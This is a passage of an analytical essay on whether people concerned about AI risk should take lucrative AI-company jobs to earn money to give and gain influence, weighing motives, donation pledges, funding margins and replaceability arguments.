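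A greedy adviser's word is nearly worthless, but her greed isn't evidence that she is wrong. Likewise, a critic who has shown that a researcher stands to gain has good reason to ignore her assurances and look at the premises, but he still needs a separate reason to reject them.

### Richard Ngo on structural power-seeking

Sincere people may find it unfair that outsiders treat them like greedy ones. Richard Ngo (2024), who worked at OpenAI at the time, explained why outsiders do this in a forum post, *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. He called a group "structurally power-seeking" if it tends to take actions that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. He thought people who work on AI safety fit this description better than most advocacy groups do. They raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, try to control how developers shape AI systems'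 values, and prefer to give jobs and grants to people who share their worries.

Ngo argued that many of their actions are ones that selfish people would also take. He wasn't accusing them of selfishness, and he accepted that nobody can get anything done without seeking some power. But an outsider who sees only someone's actions can't tell whether that person is selfish, and knows that people who take power often invent good reasons for it afterwards. So the outsider asks who would end up with more power and resists accordingly. Ngo considered this a useful habit for a society, even though it also obstructs people who mean well. His examples of such resistance include public criticism of billionaire philanthropy and conspiratorial journalism about AI safety.

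He also expected the contest to get harder. In 2024 few people believed that control over AI was an important kind of power. As more people come to believe it, those who are extremely good at winning power struggles will join in. An engineer who plans to gain influence by accumulating money might therefore be richer in five years but have less influence.

Ngo suggested working on things that outsiders can accept as legitimate, such as informing the public or preventing anyone from gaining too much power through AI. He also suggested worrying less about whether decision-makers already fear AI and more about whether they are competent. He thought his most important suggestion might be to stop believing that it is one's job to "ensure" that AI goes well. Someone who believes this has to control everyone who might spoil her plan. When that provokes resistance, she becomes more worried and seeks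 more control, which provokes more resistance. A sincere person could therefore end up treating every failure as a reason to seek more power.

#### The replies to Ngo

Several readers complained that Ngo had written this without discussing his employer, OpenAI. The company was openly trying to build "the most powerful technology humanity has yet invented" and would probably benefit if AI safety advocates had less influence. One reader compared him to a tobacco company employee advising people who worry about smoking. Such an employee may give good advice, but he should say where he works.

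Ngo added a disclaimer and a note that AI companies strongly seek power too. He had focused on safety advocates partly because people already expect companies to behave this way. A critic still objected that much of what Ngo called power-seeking consisted of people trying to stop OpenAI from gaining far more power than they themselves would ever have.

The readers were right to want the disclosure. But Ngo's argument depends on public behavior that anyone can check, so his job is a poor reason to reject it. The complaint even supports him somewhat, because his readers couldn't tell from the post whether he was offering honest advice or advice that suited OpenAI, and some became suspicious although they believed he was sincere.

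Another reader thought the term was too broad, and asked whether someone who goes to a networking event to find a job in housing policy is seeking power. Ngo answered that attending one event obviously doesn't count, but taking every chance to pitch oneself to the most powerful people in the room obviously does. He conceded that a skillful enough individual can often gain power without provoking much resistance, but thought a whole movement would find this much harder. By that reasoning, people are unlikely to organize against an individual engineer who quietly gives $2 million to a research group, but opposition becomes more likely if 2,000 of her colleagues do the same.

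The most serious disagreement was over whether people who fear AI can manage without power. One participant thought they couldn't, because merely competent leaders wouldn't do what was necessary. But he wanted any power to come with limits on its use, and he was suspicious of anyone who asks for trust now and promises to work out later what the power is for. Ngo replied that people who are very pessimistic about AI seem, from the outside, to be biased towards strategies that give them power. Neither could prove the other wrong, but they agreed that power with no stated use deserves suspicion.

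A later reviewer gave the post a score of zero. The reviewer accepted its factual claims but thought that, unless the US changed its electoral system, AI safety would divide Americans along party lines as soon as it became prominent, however modestly its advocates behaved. If so, restraint earns less goodwill than Ngo hoped, but outsiders still couldn't infer people's motives from their careers.

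### What a job or a gift reveals

Some invented numbers make this more exact. Bayes' theorem is the rule for updating a belief when new evidence arrives. Let *p* be the probability, before any evidence, that a researcher is mainly altruistic. Let *a* be the chance that an altruistic person would do what she did, and *s* the chance that a selfish person would. After seeing what she did, an observer should believe that she is altruistic with probability

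*ap* ÷ (*ap* + *s*(1 − *p*))

Suppose the observer starts with *p* at 0.5 and learns that she has taken a very well-paid job at an AI company. An altruist who accepts the resource argument would take it with probability 0.90, and a selfish person with probability 0.95. The formula gives 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.475), or about 0.49, so learning about the job barely changes the observer's estimate that she is an altruist. The table applies the same calculation to other behavior.

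| What she does | Chance if altruistic | Chance if selfish | Probability that she is altruistic, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a lucrative AI job | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Makes a public pledge that she can revoke | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Irrevocably gives away most of her wealth | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Has not given away most of her wealth | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.38 |

An irrevocable gift is strong evidence of altruism because selfish people hardly ever make one. The absence of a gift doesn't prove much, since most of the altruists in this example don't make one either. It lowers the probability of altruism to 0.38, so the person could still easily be an altruist who hasn't yet been able to sell her shares or has decided to wait.

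The result also depends on the observer's initial belief. A cynic who thinks only one AI researcher in ten is mainly altruistic would stay at about 0.10 after learning about the job, but would rise to 0.69 after learning about the gift. It also depends on how often selfish people give money away for other reasons. If a tenth of them would do it for fame or to please their colleagues, the gift would move an observer who started at even odds only to 0.80.

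Real people are rarely just altruistic or just selfish, so the formula simplifies a lot. It also measures only motives, which are one part of premise 3, the claim that this particular person would use money well. A researcher who gave everything she owned to a project that makes AI more dangerous would provide excellent evidence of her motives but none of her competence.

### A version of the argument that could fail

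To make her argument testable, the researcher has to say in advance how much money she needs, what she will use it for and when, and when she will stop earning it. She also has to name a result that would change her mind.

For example, she might write down that she will stay at the company until she has $4 million after tax or until the end of 2029, whichever comes first. She will keep $1 million and, by June 2030, give the other $3 million to groups that test AI models independently of the companies that build them. If the groups say they can't find anyone worth hiring with the money, or if no company or government has acted on their tests by the end of 2032, she will conclude that she was wrong about the value of her money and stop trying to earn more of it for this purpose.

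Each part of the plan removes an excuse. Once she has named $4 million, she can't reach it and quietly decide that she needs $10 million. She can't count a second house as a contribution to AI safety, and she can't put off giving forever. The condition about results tests premise 2, that money can change AI's course, as well as whether she keeps her word.

The results still need to be compared with what would have happened without her. A group may publish excellent tests with her $3 million when Coefficient Giving was about to give it the same sum. She can partly deal with this by asking the group, before she gives, whom else it has approached and what it will do if she says no. No plan of this kind can show whether she made a catastrophe less likely, because nobody could observe a reduction in risk of, say, a few parts in a million. She has to rely on intermediate results, such as a new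 test that companies adopt.

The researcher should be free to revise her plan, because a plan made in 2026 may look foolish in 2028. But an honest planner's revisions should go in both directions. If she made five revisions to the sum she needs, each equally likely to be up or down, all five would be upward only one time in 32. A friend who sees five upward revisions has grounds to ask why. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the rising cost of computing power, but she should be able to name it.

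A discussion among people at and around Anthropic in late 2025 shows why dates are useful. One participant was disappointed that nobody seemed to have done anything interesting with the money from an earlier sale of employees' shares. An employee replied that many people had probably used it to exercise more stock options, because tax rules made this a very effective way to donate more later. The employee added that colleagues had also done substantial things that were still largely confidential. Another participant warned that time was running out, and that being a rich philanthropist would be pointless if the world ended before the money did anything.

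Buying more shares was an extremely good investment. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion, before the funding talks that Fore (2026) described in January in *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, to about $1.5 trillion at the listing. But an altruist who wants to give more later and a selfish person who wants to be richer would both have bought the shares. The employees could make their motives easier to judge by telling someone outside the company now how much they will give and by when. Jay Bailey did something similar when he promised to donate his surplus pay and let friends ask whether he was keeping his word.

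### Have rich people kept their promises?

Promises to give money away also have a track record. The best-known is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Billionaires who sign it promise to give at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or when they die. Nobody enforces it, and its administrators don't track what the signatories give.

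*The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025) uses public announcements and press reports to estimate how much signatories have given. Of the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in 2010, 32 are still billionaires, 11 no longer are, and 14 have died. These original signatories have given an estimated $206 billion, but the study estimates that only one living couple among them, Laura and John Arnold, has given away half of their wealth. The Arnolds have donated about $4.76 billion and have $2.93 billion left.

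The signatories who have died are a better test, because they can no longer put off giving. Collins and colleagues count 22 of them in the US, of whom eight gave away at least half of their wealth and 13 gave less. The remaining person is unaccounted for, so as many as nine may have kept their promise. Most seem to have fallen short, although some of the estates are still unsettled. Only Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune in duty-free shops, gave away everything he had, about $8 billion, while he was alive.

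These estimates are rough. The study puts the combined wealth of the 14 original signatories who died at $59 billion, but gives only $43.4 billion for a group of 22 that includes them, which can't be right. The Institute for Policy Studies, which published the study, wants higher taxes on wealth, so it has an interest in finding that voluntary giving fails. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) describes the institute as progressive and notes that Collins doesn't think the Pledge should shut down.

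The result for living signatories also sounds worse than it is. They haven't broken their promise, because they can still keep it in their wills. And the method makes generous people look stingy when their investments do well. Collins and colleagues divide what someone has given by the sum of those gifts and their present wealth. If someone signs with $10 billion and immediately gives away $4 billion, her score is 40%. If her remaining $6 billion then grows to $24 billion, her score falls to 4 ÷ 28, or 14%. This has happened on a large scale, since the 32 who are still billionaires are almost four times as rich as when they signed.

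That growth is a warning for anyone who holds AI shares and means to give away most of their money. As the shares rise, they have to keep giving faster, and they will fall behind unless they deliberately speed up.

Intermediaries also still hold much of the donated money. About 80% of it went to private foundations, which the donors often control. The foundations of the living original signatories paid out a median of 9.2% of their assets in 2023. At that rate, a foundation whose investments earned nothing would take about seven years to spend half its money, and one with good returns would take far longer. That pace may be fine for funding a museum, but it is a serious problem for a donor who thinks transformative AI could arrive by 2035 and that money will do most of its good before then.

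Signing the Giving Pledge seems to be weak evidence of generosity. Fortune (2026) reports that George Soros, who never signed, has given away 76% of his net worth, while Warren Buffett, who helped found the Pledge, has given away 30%. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, and Buffett has given more in dollars. But the comparison fits the table above, where a revocable promise changes an observer's view only a little.

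The Pledge has also gone out of fashion. Only four people signed in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). This could make a new signature more informative, because selfish billionaires have less reason to sign now that it may bring mockery from other rich people instead of admiration.

#### Ten percent of an ordinary income

Members of Giving What We Can, an organization with roots in effective altruism, pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities, normally until they retire. This pledge is easier to test than the Giving Pledge, because a member can break it in the first year, while a billionaire who signs the Giving Pledge at 40 may have half a century before anyone can say he has broken it.

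Even so, nobody knows exactly how many members keep their pledge. The organization relies on members to report their own donations, and some keep giving but stop reporting. Suppose that out of 1,000 members, 500 report giving 10%, 100 report giving less and 400 report nothing. The share who kept their pledge could be from 50% to 90%. People who know that a friend has taken the pledge can learn more by asking that friend than researchers can from the reported donations.

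The pledge also requires much less. A software engineer who gives 10% of a $350,000 salary still has $315,000 before tax. Keeping that promise for years is good evidence of a habit of giving, but it doesn't show what she would do with a sudden $10 million. One participant in a discussion of Anthropic employees' plans expected at least moderate disappointment. He thought most people become more selfish as they get rich, and he could think of few people under 40 who had given away millions after a windfall, though he mentioned Dustin Moskovitz and Richard Ngo as encouraging exceptions.

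### Sam Bankman-Fried and earning to give

Sam Bankman-Fried is the most famous person to have tried earning to give, which means choosing a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. He was a student when the philosopher William MacAskill suggested the idea to him. He went to work for a trading firm and gave away a large part of his salary. Then he founded FTX, became a billionaire before he was 30, and said he would give away nearly all of his fortune. His foundation promised well over $100 million in grants in 2022, many for work on AI.

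An observer using the table would have become fairly confident that he was altruistic, because he was giving away large sums. But much of the wealth behind his later giving depended on customers' deposits, which he had used without their permission. A gift is evidence of altruism only if the giver bears the cost, and giving away other people's money costs the giver little.

In 2024 a judge sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. A few people still defend him. They point out that FTX's bankruptcy administrators recovered enough to pay most customers more than their accounts were worth when the exchange collapsed, and argue that he never meant anyone to lose money. But the administrators valued the accounts when cryptocurrency prices were low, so customers missed the later rise. And under US law, expecting to pay money back doesn't excuse getting it by deception.

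His motives remain uncertain, but they may not matter much for the resource argument. Either possibility is a problem for someone who asks the public to trust her with a fortune because she means well. If he was selfish, he fooled many people who were looking for altruists to trust. But he may have been sincere, and believing that his money would save lives may have made it easier for him to take risks with other people's money.

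Bankman-Fried also had no stopping point. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. He was willing, with some caveats, to play it repeatedly. After ten rounds, the expected value of the world would be 22% higher than at the start, but the chance that anything was left would be about one in 840. A donor with a huge number of people to help might value every extra dollar equally, and could then justify the next gamble at any level of wealth. A sum fixed in advance prevents this if she sticks to it.

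Bankman-Fried is a single case, and people hear about him because he failed spectacularly. Many others have earned to give for years without committing crimes or attracting attention. His case disproves the idea that generous plans make a person safe to trust, but it is weak evidence of how often such people prove untrustworthy.

### What Anthropic's founders and employees have promised

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80% of their wealth, the largest promise of this kind in the AI industry. Dario Amodei announced it in his January 2026 essay on AI's risks. He worried that AI would concentrate wealth enough to "break society", and he wrote that rich people had an obligation to help.

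The pledge's value depends heavily on when it is calculated. At Forbes's January estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder, it was worth about $21 billion. In October, Sataua used the price from the latest private funding round and got $79.4 billion. At the November offer price of $83, it was worth $112 billion. The pledge covers about 1.35 billion of the founders' roughly 1.69 billion shares at any price, so each $1 change in the share price changes its value by $1.35 billion.

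*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders haven't decided on the timing, amounts or recipients. Lawyers write such passages cautiously, and the founders may intend to keep their word. But the pledges have no deadline, so, as with the Giving Pledge, nobody can say that a founder has broken one while that founder is alive.

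Keeping the pledge would also be a smaller sacrifice than the percentage suggests. At the offer price, each founder would still have about $4 billion after giving away 80%, and they could keep their say over the company with only 2% of their shares. A selfish person might accept that in exchange for a good reputation. An engineer who gave away 80% of $5 million would have $1 million left and would notice the difference, so her gift would be better evidence of altruism than a founder's, though it would do less good.

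Employees have made firmer promises. About half of them take part in Anthropic's matching program, and one described their pledge of half their equity as legally binding. Canelakes cites TechCrunch's estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's matching shares would be worth about $53 billion, both at $95 a share. If the estimates are right, about two-thirds of what staff have pledged comes from early employees who get a three-for-one match instead of one-for-one.

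An employee's binding pledge is much better evidence than the founders' statement because she can't take the money back if she changes her mind. The match weakens this evidence somewhat, because even a mildly generous person may find it hard to resist giving up one dollar to send four to charity, though someone who cared only about herself would still keep the dollar.

| Promise | Approximate value | Can the donor back out? | When the shares become available |
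|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% pledge | $79 billion in October, $112 billion at the offer price | Yes | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Employees' pledged shares | $23 billion at $95 a share | No, if the pledge is binding | Most by May 2027 |
| Anthropic's match | $53 billion at $95 a share | Depends on employees' gifts under the program | Depends on when employees give |

The lock-up agreement delays both groups. Most holders have to wait up to 180 days from the November 18, 2026 prospectus, until mid-May 2027, though the restriction could end sooner once Anthropic has published its first-quarter 2027 results. The founders have to wait up to 365 days, or less if the company publishes its third-quarter results first, though some of their shares are eligible for release after about 180 days. An employee who hasn't donated her shares before the lock-up ends shouldn't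 be faulted for it.

The lock-up doesn't prevent the founders from giving away the nearly $2 billion they received from the offering. Eighty percent of that would be about $1.6 billion before tax. How they use this money over the next year will show their intentions better than the pledge does.

Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) says the fund may make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. News reports often combine the fund with the staff's pledges into a single charitable total of around $150 billion. But the fund belongs to the company and all the shareholders bear its cost, so it is not evidence of any individual's generosity.

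Even a binding pledge doesn't settle when charities will receive the money. A donor-advised fund has no annual payout requirement, so an employee's money could stay in one until long after the transition to transformative AI. If she has told people that she needed wealth to influence how AI develops, she should also tell them when she will recommend the grants.

The pledges also don't commit anyone to spend the money on AI. At least one co-founder planned to give to the Trump Accounts program, which sets up savings accounts for children, according to US Treasury secretary comments reported by AsiaOne. Many employees may prefer to buy malaria nets, which is a good use of money but doesn't test the resource argument. And an employee who has pledged her shares to a US public charity can't use them to support a candidate who wants to regulate AI, because such charities may not take part in election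 campaigns. If she wanted to get rich partly to fund political campaigns, she has to do so with the shares she kept.

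## Is it right to take a highly paid AI job for the money and influence it brings?

Even if an employee keeps every promise to give her money away, she still earned it by helping to build a technology she thinks could be catastrophic. Effective altruists have argued for more than a decade about whether donations can justify a harmful job, though their early examples were bankers and oil engineers.

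### From oil companies to AI companies

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagined a graduate called Sophie who could either work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country on $50,000 a year, or take a lucrative job at $150,000, live on $50,000 and donate the rest. MacAskill thought she would do far more good in the lucrative job. Her $100,000 would pay for two charity workers, whereas by joining the charity she would provide only one. She could also give to the best charity she knew of and switch if she found a better one. And if she turned the charity down, it would hire another doctor. If Sophie would save ten lives a week and her replacement nine, her taking the charity job would save only one extra life a week. Whoever took the lucrative job in her place would probably donate little, so charities would not otherwise get nearly all of the money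 she gave.

MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good by donating as by working for a charity herself. Her donations would fund two workers at charities ten times as cost-effective, and half the good she would have done herself would happen anyway, which doubles the advantage to 40. Most of this comes from the factor of ten, which is plausible in global health, where the best programs do about 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one, but nobody has comparable measurements for AI safety.

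MacAskill also argued that it is often better to earn a lot in a "morally controversial" career, such as oil or arms, than to earn less in an innocent one. He did not extend this argument to drug dealers or hit men.

80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, sometimes used the same reasoning in its early days to partly defend taking harmful jobs. It apologized in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). People usually can't tell how much their true effect shrinks because someone else would have done the job, and half of a large harm is still a large harm. The employer may not find anyone else at that salary, and its top candidate may be much better than the next one. 80,000 Hours still supported earning to give, mainly because some people are unusually good at making money and because donations can go wherever they are most useful.

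80,000 Hours is more cautious about jobs at AI companies. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives the short answer "it's complicated". Koehler (2024) says the organization revised the article in 2024 because the previous year's events had made it more worried about these jobs. The article recommends some jobs in safety research, information security and company policy. It advises against most others, including sales, fundraising and making models more capable, unless readers trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed. It also says that hoping to influence the company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join, and warns about "golden handcuffs", pay so good that people stay after they think they should leave.

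80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* urges people who already work at AI companies to use their influence soon, because it may not last. Its examples include Daniel Kokotajlo and Jade Leung. Leung led OpenAI's governance work and is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Both had their best-known influence after they left OpenAI.

80,000 Hours also has a conflict of interest. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours discloses the funding and Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president, and its advice is less favorable to AI companies than one might expect from those connections.

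### How much does one more donor add?

The value of a donation depends heavily on how much other donors give. An organization with one researcher may desperately need a second, while an organization with a thousand may barely notice another. A common way to model this is to assume that benefit grows with the logarithm of total funding, so that every doubling of the total does the same amount of good. If a field spends *F* dollars a year and a donor adds *d*, the extra benefit is proportional to

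ln(1 + *d* ÷ *F*), or roughly *d* ÷ *F* when *d* is small.

Adding $200,000 a year to a field that spends $200 million increases its funding by 0.1%. In a field that spends $5 billion, the same gift adds 0.004% and is worth 25 times less.

AI safety has already gone through most of that growth. Donors gave the field about $9 million in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to give more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient supplied the 2025 figure privately. It is about four times what Transformer's count of Coefficient's grants suggests, perhaps because the count covers only one category of published grants. If Coefficient carries out its plan, it alone will spend more than Jaan Tallinn thought the whole field was likely to spend.

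| Yearly spending on AI safety | What $200,000 adds | Value compared with a $5 billion field |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million (all donors, 2017) | 2.2% | About 550 times as much |
| $200 million | 0.1% | 25 times |
| $400 million (Coefficient alone, 2025) | 0.05% | 12.5 times |
| $1 billion (Coefficient's plan for 2026) | 0.02% | 5 times |
| $5 billion | 0.004% | The same |

In the model, a doubling in 2017 is worth as much as a doubling in 2027. A doubling may be worth more now, because researchers can study powerful systems instead of imagining them. But it would have to be worth 25 times as much to make up for growth from $200 million to $5 billion.

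### How much money is coming?

A field of $5 billion a year is plausible if the new AI fortunes lead to as much giving as people expect. The best-known estimate of that giving is in Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026). In May she valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at $220 billion, the Anthropic founders' pledges at $90 billion, and Anthropic employees' charitable funds, including the company's match, at $60 billion. If the donors spend 10% of this $370 billion each year, they will give $37 billion a year. Her higher figure of about $100 billion a year assumes that both companies double in value and that donors spend 15%.

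These sums cover every cause, including disease and poverty. In *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), the Center for Global Development, a think tank, already suggests ways to spend the money on vaccines and on the health of mothers and newborns. If a tenth of the $37 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive another $3.7 billion a year, for a total of about $5 billion including Coefficient's current spending.

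Anthropic's listing has made Ransohoff's estimate look a little low. At roughly current prices, the founders' pledges are worth $112 billion, and employees' pledges, including the match, are worth about $76 billion. If OpenAI's value hasn't changed since May, the total is $408 billion, or $41 billion a year at her rate.

The spending rate is much less certain than the total. Nearly 60% of Ransohoff's $370 billion belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which is not legally required to pay out a minimum share each year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). If the foundation gave away 2% a year instead of 10%, Ransohoff's $37 billion would fall to about $19 billion. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* similarly argues that the possible outcomes vary far more than a single figure of $40 billion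 suggests.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, discussed that $40 billion in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, but it shouldn't count as a second estimate. The technology news site TNW points out that his number essentially comes from Ransohoff's model, repeated by the organization that expects to benefit most.

Some new money has already arrived. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organization directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, more than double the previous amount. Someone who takes an AI job today in order to donate in 2030 should expect to be one of many donors.

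### Gaps that large funders leave

A gift to a project that nobody else will fund can do many times as much good as the average gift. *We need unhobbled donors*, an essay by someone who works on AI safety policy, reports that good projects often wait three to six months for a decision from the large funders, who also tend to avoid untested founders and public campaigns. A donor who can decide in a week may keep a project alive until a large funder is ready to expand it.

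Political money is scarcer than charitable money. US donors get no tax deduction for giving to a 501(c)(4) organization, a kind of nonprofit that can lobby without the limits that apply to charities, so fewer of them give. US law also caps what one person can give directly to a candidate, at $7,000 according to the essay. The cap is the same however rich the donor is, so a candidate who relies on direct donations needs many donors.

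These gaps support the resource argument less than they first seem to. Many professionals can afford $7,000 without joining an AI company, and taking an AI salary can make a donor less independent. METR turns down donations from AI companies, their executives, and donors it works with on major risk decisions, and it told Transformer that in practice it has been stricter than this. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, accepts no personal donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Such groups benefit more from a modest donation by someone outside the industry than from a much larger offer by an Anthropic engineer.

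An AI employee's money can still help groups that her colleagues dislike. One forum user quoted by Transformer predicted that donors in the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Groups that want to halt AI development will probably get little from Anthropic's staff. An engineer who gave to one of these groups would add to a small total, but she would also be funding an effort to stop her own work.

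### Should she give money or do the work?

The online discussion *Could this be an unusually good time to Earn To Give?* began with a military officer who could probably get a finance job paying £250,000 a year. He thought people should get rich before AI makes their labor worthless. A commenter replied that after tax and living costs he would have about £110,000 a year to give, less than an AI safety organization spends on one employee. Another pointed out that tax relief on donations would raise the amount he could give to £185,000. The blogger Nottingham shares the officer's expectation about jobs but draws the opposite conclusion. If AI replaces a London technology worker in two to six years, she will donate perhaps $100,000 to $300,000 in total instead of the million she had planned, and might do more good by working on the transition herself.

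As a rough comparison, suppose that an engineer can donate $200,000 a year, that a nonprofit researcher costs $250,000 a year with overheads, and that half of any extra money would sit unspent until it was too late to matter. Her donation then pays for 0.4 of a researcher. If she took the research job herself, she would add 0.2 of a researcher if the organization would otherwise have hired somebody 80% as good, and 1 if it would have left the job empty. Donating is better if the chance of an empty job is below 25%, where the two choices are equal (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4).

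So direct work is better for anyone so good at it that her employer would struggle to replace her. In *Could this be an unusually good time to Earn To Give?*, a commenter says that AI governance organizations would very happily have a good operations manager and spend £110,000 "like its nothing". The calculation leaves out any harm the AI job does, which would count against donating. It also leaves out what the runner-up for the direct-work job does instead, which favors direct work if he goes to another safety group.

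Giving away other people's money may be more valuable still. Luke Muehlhauser, the former Anthropic director, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without another grantmaker the money usually sits unspent. That is 150 times the engineer's $200,000. If a grantmaker made even 1% of the $30 million useful when it would otherwise have done nothing, she would add $300,000 of good work a year. Coefficient has a reason to praise a job it is trying to fill, but it would be unlikely to complain about a shortage of staff if it were short of money.

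Someone with a fortune in shares can give much more. If an early Anthropic employee gives $10 million, the three-for-one match brings the total to $40 million. That would be 0.8% of a year's funding even in a $5 billion field, as much as 200 donors giving $200,000 each. But nobody who joins now can expect the same match or the same growth in the shares.

### The case against working at an AI company

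Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thinks people who care about AI's dangers should leave AI companies at once. Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, argues that one worried person won't change a company of a thousand people that has investors to satisfy and rivals to beat, and that working there will change her. In 2016, Elmore favored putting safety-minded people into OpenAI, because a small company's culture was still open to influence. She thinks ChatGPT's success ended that, and that OpenAI later showed its safety teams were expendable.

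A commenter called Jason, who took no position on whether people should quit, suggested that nearly everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them. They can't all be right within a closed group, because any influence one member exerts is influence another receives. An average employee at Anthropic therefore shouldn't expect to influence their 5,300 colleagues more than those colleagues influence them. Some employees may be exceptions, but this is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure of being one.

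Elmore is more concerned that people who work at AI companies, hope to work there or have friends there become reluctant to criticize them. She thinks these people would do more good by helping to build public pressure. Jason asked her whether the companies might get worse if everyone she was addressing quit and others replaced them. She answered that "almost nothing would change at the labs". This supports her claim that safety staff have little influence, but it also implies that their everyday work does little harm. Her objection therefore depends mostly on what these people could achieve outside the companies.

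Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant, thought Elmore's advice was overstated and probably harmful. In his experience, people didn't inevitably become corrupt, and he thought political caution was a bigger problem among people seeking jobs in AI policy. He also argued that a Google DeepMind paper on safety affects public debate more than the same paper from an unknown group would. Elmore considers such papers "toothless" and would rather persuade the public that training ever larger models is wrong until someone can show it is safe. They disagree mainly about whether public opposition could stop AI development in time, and neither has good evidence about that.

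#### Safety research that helps the company

Remmelt Ellen, who wants to stop harmful AI development, objects even to technical safety jobs at AI companies. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, he doubts that safety researchers can keep up with engineers who are constantly making models more complex. He adds that managers can move researchers to product work they never signed up for, and that a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic people, win over politicians and reassure customers, even if the team achieves nothing.

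His most convincing reason is that safety research often makes AI more useful. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make models do what people want, and it also made chatbots good enough to sell. 80,000 Hours accepts that the method arguably sped up the whole field, but guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall.

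An employee can lessen this problem by choosing the right work. Protecting a model's weights from theft, or finding evidence that a model is dangerous, improves the product less than training it to follow instructions. She can do less about the respectability she lends the company, because outsiders see her name on its website but don't know about her doubts.

### Why Joe Carlsmith joined anyway

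When Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he stated his doubts publicly in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He put the chance of catastrophe in double digits, and wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk and that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He also argued that AI's medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the danger. In his view, the only good reason for a company to build superintelligence is that somebody else will otherwise do it.

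He said he took the job because Anthropic writes a document describing how Claude should behave, and he thought his background in philosophy suited him to work on it. He acknowledged a serious objection, that better instructions won't help much because most of the danger comes from AI that disobeys its instructions. He answered that instructions can go wrong too, as King Midas's wish did, and that their content also affects other dangers, such as powerful people misusing AI. He also expected to learn a lot, after years of writing about AI companies from outside.

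Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. The AI industry seems worse to him without Anthropic, although he points out that the comparison depends on what its staff would be doing instead. The company can study the most advanced models, share what it finds and set an example. 80,000 Hours describes a case where setting an example seems to have worked. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 on the precautions that more capable models would require, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind created similar ones within a year. Carlsmith distrusts any argument that relies on Anthropic doing good things that would cripple its business.

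He doesn't think his decision depends on the company being good overall, because a person can do good work in a harmful institution. He agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about AI, except about his own work there, as long as he made clear that he wasn't speaking for the company. If this arrangement fails, he will treat it as a strong reason to leave.

Carlsmith's beliefs are consistent, although one reader, Greg Colbourn, thought his post amounted to a complete justification for not working at Anthropic. A doctor may think a war should end and still treat wounded soldiers, even though some of them will go back and fight. Safety research can similarly end up improving a product. Carlsmith's reasons also have little to do with money. They support taking a job whose tasks reduce risk, so they don't apply to an engineer who wants to sell more subscriptions and donate her bonus.

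### Would someone else take the job?

Nearly everyone who defends taking these jobs claims that another person would do the work anyway, which is often partly true. Suppose a talented engineer would bring forward a dangerous model by ten days, and the runner-up by eight. If the company would certainly hire the runner-up, her taking the job speeds up the model by only two days. If there is a one-in-five chance that the company would leave the job empty, she speeds it up by an expected 3.6 days (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10).

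But the runner-up may take a job at a rival company, whose own runner-up goes to a third. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the Iteration Effect. At the end of the chain, either somebody leaves the industry or the industry has one more worker than before. AI companies pay very high salaries and hire quickly, which suggests that they are short of talented people and that the industry often gains a worker. In that case, the engineer's effect is much closer to the full ten days than to two.

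A related defense is that one more worker hardly matters. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours defended jobs that advance AI by noting that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds only a six-thousandth. The adviser thought the skills and position the researcher would gain could do much more for safety. But anyone who dismisses a six-thousandth as too small to matter would also have to dismiss a $200,000 donation to a $1 billion field, which is only a five-thousandth of the total.

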